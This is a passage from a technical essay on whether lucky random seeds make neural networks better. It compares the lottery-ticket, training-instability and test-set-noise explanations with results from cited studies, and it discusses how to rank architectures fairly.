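| Subnetworks | Chance of at least one lucky one | Between-seed standard deviation |
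| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.29 points |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.48 points |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 0.007 points |

With 10 million subnetworks, only about one initialisation in 22,000 lacks a ticket, so almost every run benefits and the seed hardly matters. Real networks have far more subnetworks. The number of ways to keep 3.6% of LeNet's weights has about 17,900 digits.

This fits Frankle and Carbin's use of the hypothesis to explain why large networks train more reliably than small ones. Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019) describe it the same way in *Playing the Lottery with Rewards and Multiple Languages*, saying that extra weights help by making a lucky subnetwork more likely to be present. But if nearly every run succeeds because it contains such a subnetwork, the hypothesis does less to explain why some runs succeed more than others.

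Theoretical work on a stronger version of the hypothesis supports the same conclusion. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes a proof that a large enough random network contains an untrained subnetwork that approximates any given target network. Good subnetworks also seem common in pretrained language models. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning works when it updates only a random subset of such a model's weights, as long as the subset isn't too small. Pretrained weights are no longer random, so this result is weak evidence about initialisations.

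The formula assumes that subnetworks are independent, but they aren't, because most of them share weights. If each subnetwork uses 3.6% of LeNet's weights, only 27 can have no weights in common. With 27 independent subnetworks, p would have to be about 10% for a ticket to be present 95% of the time. The effective number of independent subnetworks must lie between 27 and the number with 17,900 digits, but nobody knows where, so the objection can't be used to calculate a probability for a real network.

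A good reply is that tickets can vary in quality rather than simply winning or losing. Suppose their quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and training always finds the best one. The quality of the best ticket then has a standard deviation of 0.59 with 10 independent tickets, 0.43 with 100 and still about 0.25 with a million. So some variation between seeds would remain even if every network had plenty of good tickets. This saves the explanation only if training finds the best ticket, or at least one whose quality depends on the initialisation, which hasn't been tested.

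### Larger networks and resetting to early training

The original procedure fails on larger networks trained with standard recipes. In Frankle and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the widely used ResNet-50 reached 76.1% accuracy. Its subnetworks reached 73.7% with their original initial weights and 73.4% with new ones.

They fixed this by changing step 4 of the procedure to reset the remaining weights to their values from a point early in training, rather than to their initial values. ResNet-50 subnetworks matched the full network if that point was about 5.5% of the way through training. For ResNet-20, a much smaller network for CIFAR-10, 0.8% was enough. An earlier version of the work, *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), restates the hypothesis to allow for this later starting point.

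For ResNet-20, less than 1% of training means 500 steps with 128 images each, or more than one full pass through the training set. By then the weights reflect the data and the order of the images. Frankle and colleagues stop calling these subnetworks winning tickets, because the subnetworks don't start from random weights. So the original evidence for lucky initial weights is missing for larger networks trained in the standard way.

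Frankle and colleagues also found that, at the most extreme levels of pruning, subnetworks matched the full network only when they were stable. To test stability, they trained the same subnetwork twice from the same starting weights, with different data orders and augmentation, and then blended the two sets of trained weights in various proportions. They called the subnetwork stable if the blends had almost the same error as the two trained networks.

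This is a problem for an explanation based on initial weights alone. The tickets that pass the original test come from settings where the data order makes little difference to the solution. But the full networks, whose scores vary from seed to seed, were mostly not stable at initialisation. For every full network except LeNet, blending the weights of two copies trained from the same initial weights raised the error to the level of random guessing. The two copies could still score equally well, so this doesn't rule out lucky initial weights, but the data order clearly affects which solution training finds.

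Tickets also exist outside image classifiers. Yu and colleagues reset a translation model with 210 million weights to an early point in training and kept a third of its weights. The pruned model scored 28.9 on BLEU, a measure of how closely translations match human ones, against 29.2 for the full model. In a smaller language model, resetting to the initial weights was only slightly worse than resetting to a later point. The benefit of tickets varied much more across Atari games. In some, tickets did far better than random subnetworks, while in Krull both did well even after extreme pruning.

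### Different tickets from the same initial weights

If an initialisation were lucky because of one special subnetwork, training from it repeatedly should keep finding that subnetwork. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, tested this on two small networks and a ResNet, using five initialisations of each. They ran the pruning procedure five times from each initialisation and let the other sources of randomness vary.

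The five runs found different subnetworks, which overlapped about as much as chance predicts. Two random masks that each keep half the weights should share about half of the weights they keep. At that size, the overlap in most layers was between 45% and 55%. When Grosse and Backes partly fixed the other randomness, the overlap rose well above chance. In one layer of the small CIFAR-10 network, it rose from around 5% to between 15% and 25%.

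They conclude that each initialisation contains many capable subnetworks, and that the rest of training determines which one emerges. This is evidence against a single lucky subnetwork, but an initialisation could still be lucky if its subnetworks were better on average. Many of the smallest subnetworks were also less accurate than the full networks, so not all of them were winning tickets in the original sense.

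The near-chance overlap is hard to reconcile with Frankle and Carbin's finding that, in most layers of LeNet, weights that started far from zero were more likely to survive pruning. If that were true in Grosse and Backes' networks, two masks from the same initial weights should overlap more than chance predicts, because both would favour the same large weights. The two studies used different networks and training recipes, and it isn't clear which result is more typical.

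Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, suggest how quite different masks could preserve the same thing. In their toy networks, a ticket preserves a family of compatible starting points for the features that the network will learn. When they retrained a ticket, the same feature often appeared in a different unit. The starting points were already near the final features, although Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket's individual weights move a long way. Both findings can be true because the studies measure distance differently. But if many units can serve equally well, the exact initial weights are less likely to matter much.

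### The role of signs

A weight has a size and a sign, and the sign determines whether a connection raises or lowers the next neuron's input. Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find a Winning Sign*, looked for a mask and a set of signs that would together work with any initialisation. They repeatedly trained and pruned a network without resetting its weights, and recorded the signs of the remaining weights. Then they drew new random weights, replaced their signs with the recorded ones and trained the resulting subnetwork.

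At first this didn't work well, because the signs had been learned together with the settings of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Oh and colleagues solved this by randomly blending those settings with their initial values while finding the mask, so that the network couldn't depend on them. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet when the subnetworks started from new random sizes. The full network reached 75.26%.

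| Weights kept | Signs found without blending | Signs found with blending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27% | 73.20% | 74.65% |
| 14% | 71.94% | 73.65% |

The improved method comes within about 0.6 points of the full network when it keeps 27% of the weights and starts from a new random draw. This suggests that a good mask with the right signs is nearly enough, even without the ticket's exact initial weights.

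It also fits with an earlier test. Frankle and Carbin added random noise to the initial weights of LeNet tickets. Noise with half the standard deviation of the initial weights barely changed the accuracy, and even noise three times as large as the weights left the tickets better than a new draw did. If the initial weights follow a bell curve, about 85% of them keep their sign with the smaller noise and 60% with the larger. (The noisy weights also keep some information about size, so the test doesn't isolate the signs.)

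However, Oh and colleagues' signs came from a trained network, so they contain information about the data. A random draw gets about half of any given set of signs right, and this share hardly varies in a large network (with a million weights, its standard deviation is 0.05 percentage points). If the luck of an initialisation depended on this share, all seeds would be almost equally lucky. Larger differences could arise if a few signs mattered much more than the rest, or if training could choose among many masks with different signs.

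### What the explanation predicts

The explanation is most useful in its strict form, in which the initial weights account for all of the luck, because researchers can then test its predictions without finding a ticket.

If the lottery-ticket explanation is right, an initialisation that scores above average should do so again when the data order changes. Let h be the share of the between-seed variance that comes from the initial weights alone. The scores of two runs with the same initial weights and independent data orders have a correlation of h. Suppose σ is 0.2 points and an initialisation scores 0.4 points above the expected score in one run. In the next run, it should score 0.4 points above again if h = 1, but only 0.1 points above on average if h = 0.25, assuming normally distributed scores.

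Abu Ayyash's five runs of a small language model don't distinguish these cases, because they differed only in their initial weights and all used the same data order. Their scores differed, but the results don't show whether the same initialisations would score best with another data order. Testing that requires a crossed experiment, which trains each of several initialisations with each of several data orders.

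The strict version also predicts that the spread between runs should vanish if they all start from the same weights, even if everything else varies. In *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019) tested an extreme case, a convolutional network in which almost all weights start at zero and the others share a single value in each layer. They compare this to buying several lottery tickets with the same numbers. With only 1% dropout to make the neurons diverge, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for a similar network with ordinary random weights. Without dropout, tiny rounding differences in the graphics processor were enough to start training, but when the researchers removed these too, accuracy stayed at 10%.

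So good accuracy doesn't require a lucky draw of initial weights, at least in this network. The paper gives one accuracy per setting, so it doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary. If those runs varied as much as runs with ordinary random weights, that would be strong evidence that most of the luck comes from something other than the initial weights.

Wider networks should do better on average and vary less between seeds, because they contain more subnetworks. In the bell-curve example, going from 100 to a million independent tickets raises the expected quality of the best one from 2.5 to about 4.9 and lowers its standard deviation from 0.43 to about 0.25. Frankle and Carbin have some evidence that wider networks do better. They pruned LeNet networks of different widths to the same number of weights, and those that had started out wider were more accurate. But they note that the wider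 networks also had more neurons left after pruning, which allows wiring that a narrower network can't have. A smaller spread between seeds in wider networks would be weak support for the lottery-ticket explanation, because extra width could also reduce the spread by making training less sensitive to noise in general.

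## The instability explanation of lucky runs

If training magnifies small differences, a run can score well by luck without starting from unusually good weights. A change in the order of the images, or even a rounding error, could lead to different final weights and a slightly different score. The initial weights would then be only one of many sources of variation, and weights that did well in one run would be no more likely than any others to do well in the next.

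### Varying one source of randomness at a time

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured the effect of each source of randomness. They gave all but one source its own seed. For each seed, they trained 100 networks with different values of that seed and kept the others fixed. The remaining source, rounding noise from cuDNN, a library for running neural networks on graphics processors, has no seed, so they could only switch it on or off. Switching it off reduces speed by about 15%.

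The network was a 14-layer ResNet, which reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 epochs.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Initial weights | 0.23 points |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 points |
| Augmentation | 0.23 points |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 points |
| Everything except the initial weights | 0.22 points |
| All four sources | 0.26 points |

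The four sources had almost the same effect. In every condition, two networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images on average, so rounding noise made the networks differ about as much as new initial weights did.

If the four effects were independent and additive, their variances would add, and the total standard deviation would be √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) = 0.47 points. The measured value was only 0.26. A likely reason is that any change gives the run a new draw from roughly the same distribution of scores, and changing four things at once still gives only one new draw. The effect of an initialisation then depends on the data order and noise that go with it, which statisticians call an interaction.

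Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern across five tasks, including image classification and language understanding. They tried 200 seeds for each source of variation. The initial weights and the data order contributed about equally, and the separate variances again didn't sum to the combined variance. Drawing a new sample of training and test examples generally produced over twice the variance of either.

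### Changing one weight by one bit

Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would produce this much variation. They trained the ResNet twice with identical settings and no rounding noise, but changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from -0.0066514308 to -0.0066514313.

After one epoch, the accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 points (25.74% and 25.56%). The gap grew to 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 points after three (41.27% and 30.85%). It later shrank, and the networks finished at 90.0% and 90.12%. When Summers and Dinneen repeated this with 100 random one-bit changes, the final accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, nearly as much as with completely new initial weights. This explains why different sources of randomness produce similar amounts of variation, since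 any change to the weights, however small, causes at least this much.

Linear models, which have no hidden layers, don't show this instability. Their loss has no separate minima for training to end up in, and a one-bit change didn't alter any test predictions. Adding one fully connected hidden layer brought the instability back, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points for one-bit changes and 0.31 for new initial weights. With a convolutional hidden layer instead, the figures were 0.14 and 0.26. In that network, one-bit changes produced less than a third of the variance that new weights did, so the initial weights may have had a larger effect of their own.

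If the lottery-ticket explanation is right, wider networks should vary less from run to run because they contain more tickets. Summers and Dinneen trained the ResNet at widths from an eighth to eight times the original. With all sources of randomness, the standard deviation fell from 0.86 points in the narrowest network to 0.13 in the widest. But it also fell with one-bit changes, from 0.66 to 0.11 points, although those runs all started with practically the same weights and therefore the same tickets. The smaller spread in wider networks is thus little evidence for lottery tickets.

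### When the randomness enters

Most of the variation in final accuracy remains even when runs share the same initial weights and the first tenth of training. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of a network identically for a chosen number of epochs, then let the randomness differ. When the copies diverged after 50 of the 500 epochs, their final accuracies varied nearly as much as when they diverged from the start. Later divergence reduced the spread only gradually.

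Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, seem to find the opposite. They trained two identical copies of a small ResNet with the same data order and augmentation, but disturbed the weights of one copy once. They then blended the two sets of final weights, much as Frankle and colleagues did to test stability, and measured how much the loss rose between them. Changing a single weight at the start of training caused a large rise. Small disturbances made 0.5% of the way through, after about 125 steps, had far less effect. Halfway through, only disturbances about a tenth as large as the initial weights had any effect. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same contrast between early and late disturbances.

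The results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights only once, while the runs in the earlier experiment kept receiving different randomness until the end. The two experiments also measure different things. Networks can reach very different solutions and still score about the same. All the CIFAR-10 networks that Kwok and colleagues trained had test accuracies between 88% and 90%. Their experiment shows that early changes affect which solution training finds, but not that these changes determine which runs score well.

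Kwok and colleagues made training more stable by using a wider, shallower network and by raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, but even together these changes didn't remove the instability. The divergence didn't grow exponentially, whereas it would in a textbook chaotic system.

Instability may partly be a side effect of fast training. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) tested a small network at many learning rates. The network reached 90% test accuracy fastest near the rate at which every initialisation became sensitive to tiny changes. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025), the final loss of another small network depended on its initial weights in a fractal pattern. This suggests that even when nothing else varies, a very small change to a lucky set of initial weights can produce an unlucky one.

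### Language models

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, ran a similar test on a language model with 300 million weights. They trained five models per condition and measured the standard deviation of the loss on held-out text:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of loss |
| --- | --- |
| Initial weights | 0.0076 |
| Data order | 0.0072 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

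Kim and colleagues note that this agrees with Summers and Dinneen and with later work by Jordan, whose *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* examines whether lucky seeds do better on new data. But a standard deviation estimated from five models is typically off by about 35%. If the two effects were independent and additive, the combined figure would be 0.0105, which the measured 0.0082 is too imprecise to rule out.

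The seed can matter much more when the test data differ from the training data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that changing either the initial weights or the data order did not affect accuracy on familiar kinds of data, but could change accuracy on unfamiliar data by more than 90 points in the most extreme cases. The two had about equal effects.

Larger language models may end up less affected by the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training and then diverged sharply. They later converged again slowly, though faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones.

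### Whether some initialisations are still better

Some initialisations may still be better than others, even though the spreads are equal. Suppose again that h is the share of the variance that comes from the initial weights alone. Fixing those weights removes that share on average, so the standard deviation falls from σ to σ√(1 - h). With h = 0.25, this is a drop of only 13%, which is easy to miss even with 100 runs per condition.

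The ResNet figures give a rough estimate of h. The standard deviation was 0.26 points with all sources varying and 0.22 with the initial weights fixed, so h = 1 - (0.22/0.26)² = 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.14. The same calculation for the test loss gives -0.06, with a standard error of about 0.2. So the initial weights may have no effect of their own, or they may account for a sizeable minority of the luck. Both estimates rely on a single fixed initialisation, which may not be typical.

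Summers and Dinneen acknowledge that their choice of fixed seeds could affect the comparison, and that training every combination of seeds would take far too many runs. On a smaller scale, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined ten initialisations with ten data orders and found that the combination mattered rather than either one alone.

### Using the same seed for every architecture

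Some researchers use one fixed seed for all their experiments, hoping to make comparisons more consistent. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, found this practice in 24 of 85 papers on language processing and calls it risky, partly because the same seed doesn't guarantee the same result, especially on graphics processors. Engineers can fix that problem. The training system for the language model DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic down to the last bit, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). A lucky run on such a system is repeatable, but its score is still no more typical of the architecture.

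Fixing the initial weights also removes little noise. In the ResNet experiment, it lowered the standard deviation by about 15%. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) analysed 125 runs of the language model BERT and found that fixing the seed for fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) left the variance within 20% of its full value on all three tasks. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, cite Zhuang and colleagues, who similarly concluded that controlling randomness in only one part of the system doesn't effectively reduce the overall variation.

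Repeated runs with the same initial weights can even give a worse average. If those weights happen to be good, every run benefits, and the error doesn't shrink with more runs. For n runs,

```
variance of the average, initial weights fixed  = h × σ² + (1 - h) × σ²/n
variance of the average, initial weights varied = σ²/n
```

With σ = 0.26 and h = 0.28, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.15 points if all ten start from the same weights and 0.08 if the starting weights vary. Partly for this reason, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible.

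A better design trains every architecture with the same several seeds. But the same seed doesn't give two architectures matching weights. A random number generator produces one long sequence, and the network takes its weights from that sequence in order. If the first layer has 1,000 weights in one architecture and 1,200 in the other, the second layer starts at number 1,001 in one and 1,201 in the other. From then on, the weights are unrelated. If the program shuffles the images with numbers from the same sequence, the data order will differ as well.

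Even within one architecture, a seed that is lucky with one training recipe may not be lucky with another. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) trained a language model with four optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes), using the same three seeds for each. Seed 1337 gave the worst of the three losses with AdamW and the best with NorMuon. With only three seeds, this could easily be chance, but it is what the instability explanation predicts.

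The two rankings from Yang and colleagues are stronger evidence because they agreed only moderately. If a seed helped every architecture equally, their order would stay the same.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, notes that shared seeds can make a comparison noisier if the two sets of scores are negatively correlated. Sharma tested shared seeds on two versions of a simulated economy that differed in one policy tool. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations were between 0.68 and 0.99, and pairing the scores by seed narrowed the 95% confidence interval for the effect on one measure of inequality from [-0.097, 0.018] to [-0.052, -0.027]. Sharma suggests that a given seed led both versions to similar tax policies. Two architectures with unrelated initial weights are less likely to behave alike when they share a seed.

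Sharing works better for things that affect both architectures directly, such as the test data. In *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), the same three splits of a bike-rental dataset gave the best results for every algorithm, and another split gave the worst. A shared factor like this might also explain why the robot-control models' scores had a correlation of 0.98 across seeds. Researchers who share seeds should therefore measure the correlation before relying on any gain.

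Another option is to reduce the noise within each run. Summers and Dinneen saved the ResNet at five points in a single training run, lowering the learning rate to zero before each one, and averaged the five networks' predictions. When they also averaged over each image and its mirror image, the standard deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.15 points with no extra training. A comparison then needs about a third as many runs for the same precision. However, it ranks architectures by their averaged predictions, and the best architectures by that measure might not be the best as single networks.

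## The test-set explanation of lucky runs

Instability explains why two runs produce different networks, but the network with the higher score is not necessarily better. A test set is only a sample of the images a network could classify, and a network can score well by happening to get that sample's hard images right. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan argues that nearly all the luck in ordinary image classifiers' scores is of this kind, so a lucky run would score about average on a different test set.

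### Lucky seeds on new images

Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs for each length. The runs differed in everything the seed controls, including the initial weights, data order and augmentation.

| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Gap between best and worst run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
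| 16 | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
| 64 | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the luckiest runs exceeded 95%. To see whether their seeds produced better networks, Jordan split the test set into odd-numbered and even-numbered images, 5,000 of each. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, these runs were about 0.26 points above average on the half used to pick them, so more than nine tenths of their lead disappeared on the other half. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

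With little or no training, the scores on the two halves were strongly correlated. Some untrained networks got 14% of the images right, while others got 6%. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.87 points, but independent guesses on 10,000 images would give only 0.3. An untrained network probably gives the same answer to many similar images, so it gets whole groups of them right or wrong together.

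### Independent errors

Jordan's explanation is that a fully trained network makes nearly independent errors, so a run that gets one image wrong is about as likely as any other run to get another image wrong. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs should get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. The predicted and actual figures differed by more than two percentage points for only five of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images.

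A test score is then like the result of many coin tosses, each with its own bias. Its variance over runs is

```
variance of test accuracy = (1/n²) × Σ ε(1 - ε)
```

where n is the number of test images and ε is the share of runs that get a particular image wrong. Here is an invented test set of five images:

| Image | ε | ε(1 - ε) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
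| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.41, so the variance is 0.41/25 = 0.0164 and the standard deviation is 12.8 percentage points. All of the variance comes from images 3 and 4, because every run gives the same result on the others. With 2,000 images of each kind, the standard deviation would be 0.29 points.

The error bar on a test score is usually calculated from the variance p(1 - p)/n, where p is the average error rate and n is the number of test images. This formula treats all images as equally hard. For these five images, it gives a standard deviation of 21.2 points, which is too high. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 64 epochs, it gives about 0.23 points, while Jordan's formula gives 0.145 and the observed value was 0.149.

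A network's errors on different questions may not be independent, because one training seed affects all of its answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that independence between questions holds for the seeds used to sample a language model's answers, but not for training seeds. Researchers therefore need to check whether Jordan's formula fits each new kind of network.

### How much better a lucky network really is

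Call a network's accuracy on an endless supply of new images of the same kind its true accuracy. If errors are independent, every run should have almost the same true accuracy, because good and bad luck cancel over enough images. If some runs really are better, they tend to be right on many images at once, which raises the variance above the formula's prediction. Jordan uses this excess to estimate how much true accuracy varies:

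```
variance of true accuracy = n/(n - 1) × (observed variance - variance from independent errors)
```

With the rounded figures above, the difference is 0.149² - 0.145² = 0.0012, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.034 points. Jordan's estimate is 0.033. The variance of true accuracy is therefore about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set, and the standard deviation about 4.5 times smaller. The result was similar for 1,000 runs of an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, where the standard deviation was 0.118 points on the validation images and an estimated 0.034 for true accuracy.

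This leaves little room for the lottery-ticket explanation in these networks. Even if the initial weights caused all of the variation in true accuracy, an initialisation one standard deviation better than average would raise accuracy on new images by only about 0.03 points. An initialisation could still be reliably lucky on one test set if it made the network more likely to get certain images in that set right.

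### Why calibrated networks vary

Jordan traces the test-set variance to calibration, a property that Jiang and colleagues had earlier found in trained networks. If the runs are calibrated as a group, then among all the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats.

The consequences are easiest to work out with two classes, positive and negative. Suppose a share q of runs label an image positive. By calibration, the image is positive with probability q. A random run is then wrong with probability q(1 - q) + (1 - q)q = 2q(1 - q). The image's contribution to the variance, ε(1 - ε), is q(1 - q) whichever label is correct, so it is half of the expected error rate. If true accuracy hardly varies, this gives

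```
variance of test accuracy ≈ error rate / (2n)
```

An error rate of 10% on 10,000 images therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, each made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it fitted the observed variation closely (R² = 0.996). For tasks like these, a researcher can estimate the seed noise from the error rate of a single run.

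If every run gave the same answer to every image, calibration would require all the answers to be correct. So a calibrated group of networks that makes errors has to disagree on some images, and these disagreements make test scores vary between runs. With more than two classes, calibration sets only a minimum for this variance. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the minimum standard deviation is about 0.075 points, half of what Jordan observed. Calibration also doesn't limit how much true accuracy can vary, so the small variation in true accuracy is a separate finding. Why trained networks are calibrated is still mostly unknown.

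### How this fits with instability

Jordan also repeated Summers and Dinneen's experiment separating the sources of randomness, with 4,000 runs per condition. After one epoch, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.33 points when the initial weights, data order and augmentation all varied. Varying only one of them reduced the variance by 25–40%. After 64 epochs the difference was gone, with a standard deviation of 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all three did.

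A small change to one weight caused nearly as much variation as a change of seed, like the one-bit changes in the earlier study. Jordan multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and trained for 128 epochs. The resulting network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with different seeds.

So the two explanations are compatible. Instability changes which of the hard images a network gets right, but after long training it hardly changes how many it would get right in a very large sample.

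### Choosing a network to use

*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* concluded instead that some seeds are "intrinsically better" than others. Picard inferred this after training 500 networks on CIFAR-10 and finding that the spread in their accuracy stayed constant after the average stopped rising, at around epoch 25. But independent errors would also produce a constant spread, because the test set is fixed and the same images stay hard. Picard didn't check the lucky seeds on a second set of images.

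A rough calculation suggests that test-set noise explains most of Picard's spread too. Picard's networks had an average error rate of 9.3%, against 5.6% for Jordan's. If the variance from independent errors is proportional to the error rate, those errors would give Picard's networks a standard deviation of about 0.19 points. The observed value was 0.20.

Searching for a lucky seed is therefore a poor use of compute for networks like these. By Jordan's figures, the best of 100 seeds should score about 0.37 points above average on the test set. Only about a twentieth of the variance in scores reflects real differences between the networks, so the expected gain on new images from 99 extra training runs is about 0.02 points.

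### Ranking architectures on a finite test set

The same noise still matters for ranking architectures. Suppose two architectures differ by 0.1 points in true accuracy, and both have the noise that Jordan measured. The table shows how often the worse one would come first with different numbers of runs and test images, assuming the images don't favour either architecture.

| Test images | One run each | Four runs each |
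| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 32% | 17% |
| 40,000 | 19% | 4% |
| 160,000 | 7% | 0.2% |

Four times as many test images help nearly as much as four times as many runs, without any extra training.

A test set may happen to contain more images that suit one of the architectures. Using more images also reduces this problem, which using more seeds can't do. Suppose the two architectures' error rates on individual images typically differ by 10 percentage points, in either direction. On 10,000 images, the difference in average score would then typically be off by 10/√10,000 = 0.1 points, which is as large as the gap in the example, however many seeds the researcher used.

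*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a more general model to compare two architectures for agents that act on grid maps, with the same 30 training seeds for both. It separates differences between seeds, differences in difficulty between maps, the interaction of seed and map, and the noise from evaluating the same network again. In a model of this kind, an architecture's average score over S seeds, M maps and R evaluations has the variance

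```
seed/S + map/M + interaction/(S × M) + evaluation noise/(S × M × R)
```

where each word stands for the variance from that source. Adding seeds can't reduce the map term, and adding maps can't reduce the seed term. For Jordan's classifiers, with images in place of maps, the seed term is the small variance of true accuracy, and the independent errors belong to the interaction. That is why extra test images help so much.

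The choice of images can change the order of architectures with similar accuracy, even when validation and test accuracy are highly correlated overall. Ying and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between the two in NAS-Bench-101 after 108 epochs, but the table includes many poor architectures, which widen the range of accuracies and so raise the correlation. Dong and colleagues compared rankings across the validation and test sets of three image datasets, and the agreement fell sharply when they kept only the top architectures.

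If researchers can't collect and label extra test images, they have to take them from the training set, which makes the networks worse. Cross-validation, which Dushatskiy and colleagues used for medical scans, avoids most of this loss.

### Short training

Independent errors alone don't explain the variation after short training. After four epochs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but Jordan observed 0.56. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points, so some of these networks were better than others. Nearly all of that difference comes from the seed, so it would change in the next run of the same architecture.

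Many searches save compute by training candidates only briefly. In Dong and colleagues' NATS-Bench, for example, the methods that train each candidate separately use its validation accuracy after 12 epochs. A larger validation set helps much less in such a search. With Jordan's four-epoch figures, quadrupling the number of images would lower the noise only from 0.56 to about 0.53 points. More seeds or longer training would help more.

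Averaging short runs may not save any compute. Sixteen runs of four epochs take as much training as one run of 64, and their average has a standard error of 0.14 points, almost the same as the noise in the single long run. The average also measures accuracy after four epochs, which may rank the architectures differently from accuracy after 64. But the architectures may differ more in accuracy after four epochs than after 64, which would make short runs more informative than this comparison suggests.

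In the larger NAS-Bench-101 study, Ying and colleagues also found that repeated runs differed less after longer training. They tested two search methods that train candidates briefly at first, then train only the most promising for longer. The methods didn't give their usual speedup, and Ying and colleagues attributed this to low correlations between architectures' rankings after short and long training. Seed noise would lower these correlations, but so would real differences in how fast architectures learn.

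In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Klein and Hutter (2019) trained 62,208 configurations of a small network four times on each of four datasets. The noise again fell with longer training, and it was larger for some configurations than for others. Rankings after short training agreed less with the final ranking when only the best configurations were compared.

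The learning rate can have a similar effect. In Jordan's experiments, a rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the least noise. Doubling it raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased the variance of true accuracy about fivefold. A search that uses one learning rate for every architecture may therefore give some of them a lower expected score and more real variation between seeds.

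### Unstable fine-tuning

Independent errors can never produce more variance than p(1 - p)/n, the usual error-bar formula. If the variance in scores between seeds is clearly higher, some networks must be better than others.

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
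| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

For BERT-Base, the top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For BERT-Large, most of the variation came from real differences between the trained networks, so it makes sense to train several times and keep the best one. Jordan cites earlier work suggesting that raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and training longer at a lower rate can reduce this instability.

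Recent language models can be even less stable. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports scores of 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% for three training seeds of one recipe on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. By the usual formula, the standard deviation would be at most about 2.2 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the usual error bar, so at least some of it was probably real. In such cases, more test questions won't make up for having too few seeds.

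Whether luck carries over also depends on what the score measures. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, repeated the split test with certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that no small change to the pixels alters the network's answer. They trained ten networks on MNIST and ten on photographs of Mars, and tested each on 100 images. At one size of pixel change, the MNIST networks' scores had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, far above the usual formula's maximum of 5 points, and the correlation between the two halves was above 0.96. So some of these networks really were more robust than others, although their accuracies were almost equal (partly because Le and Cao stopped training at a fixed accuracy). On the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.31, which could easily be due to chance with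 only ten networks.

### Test images of a different kind

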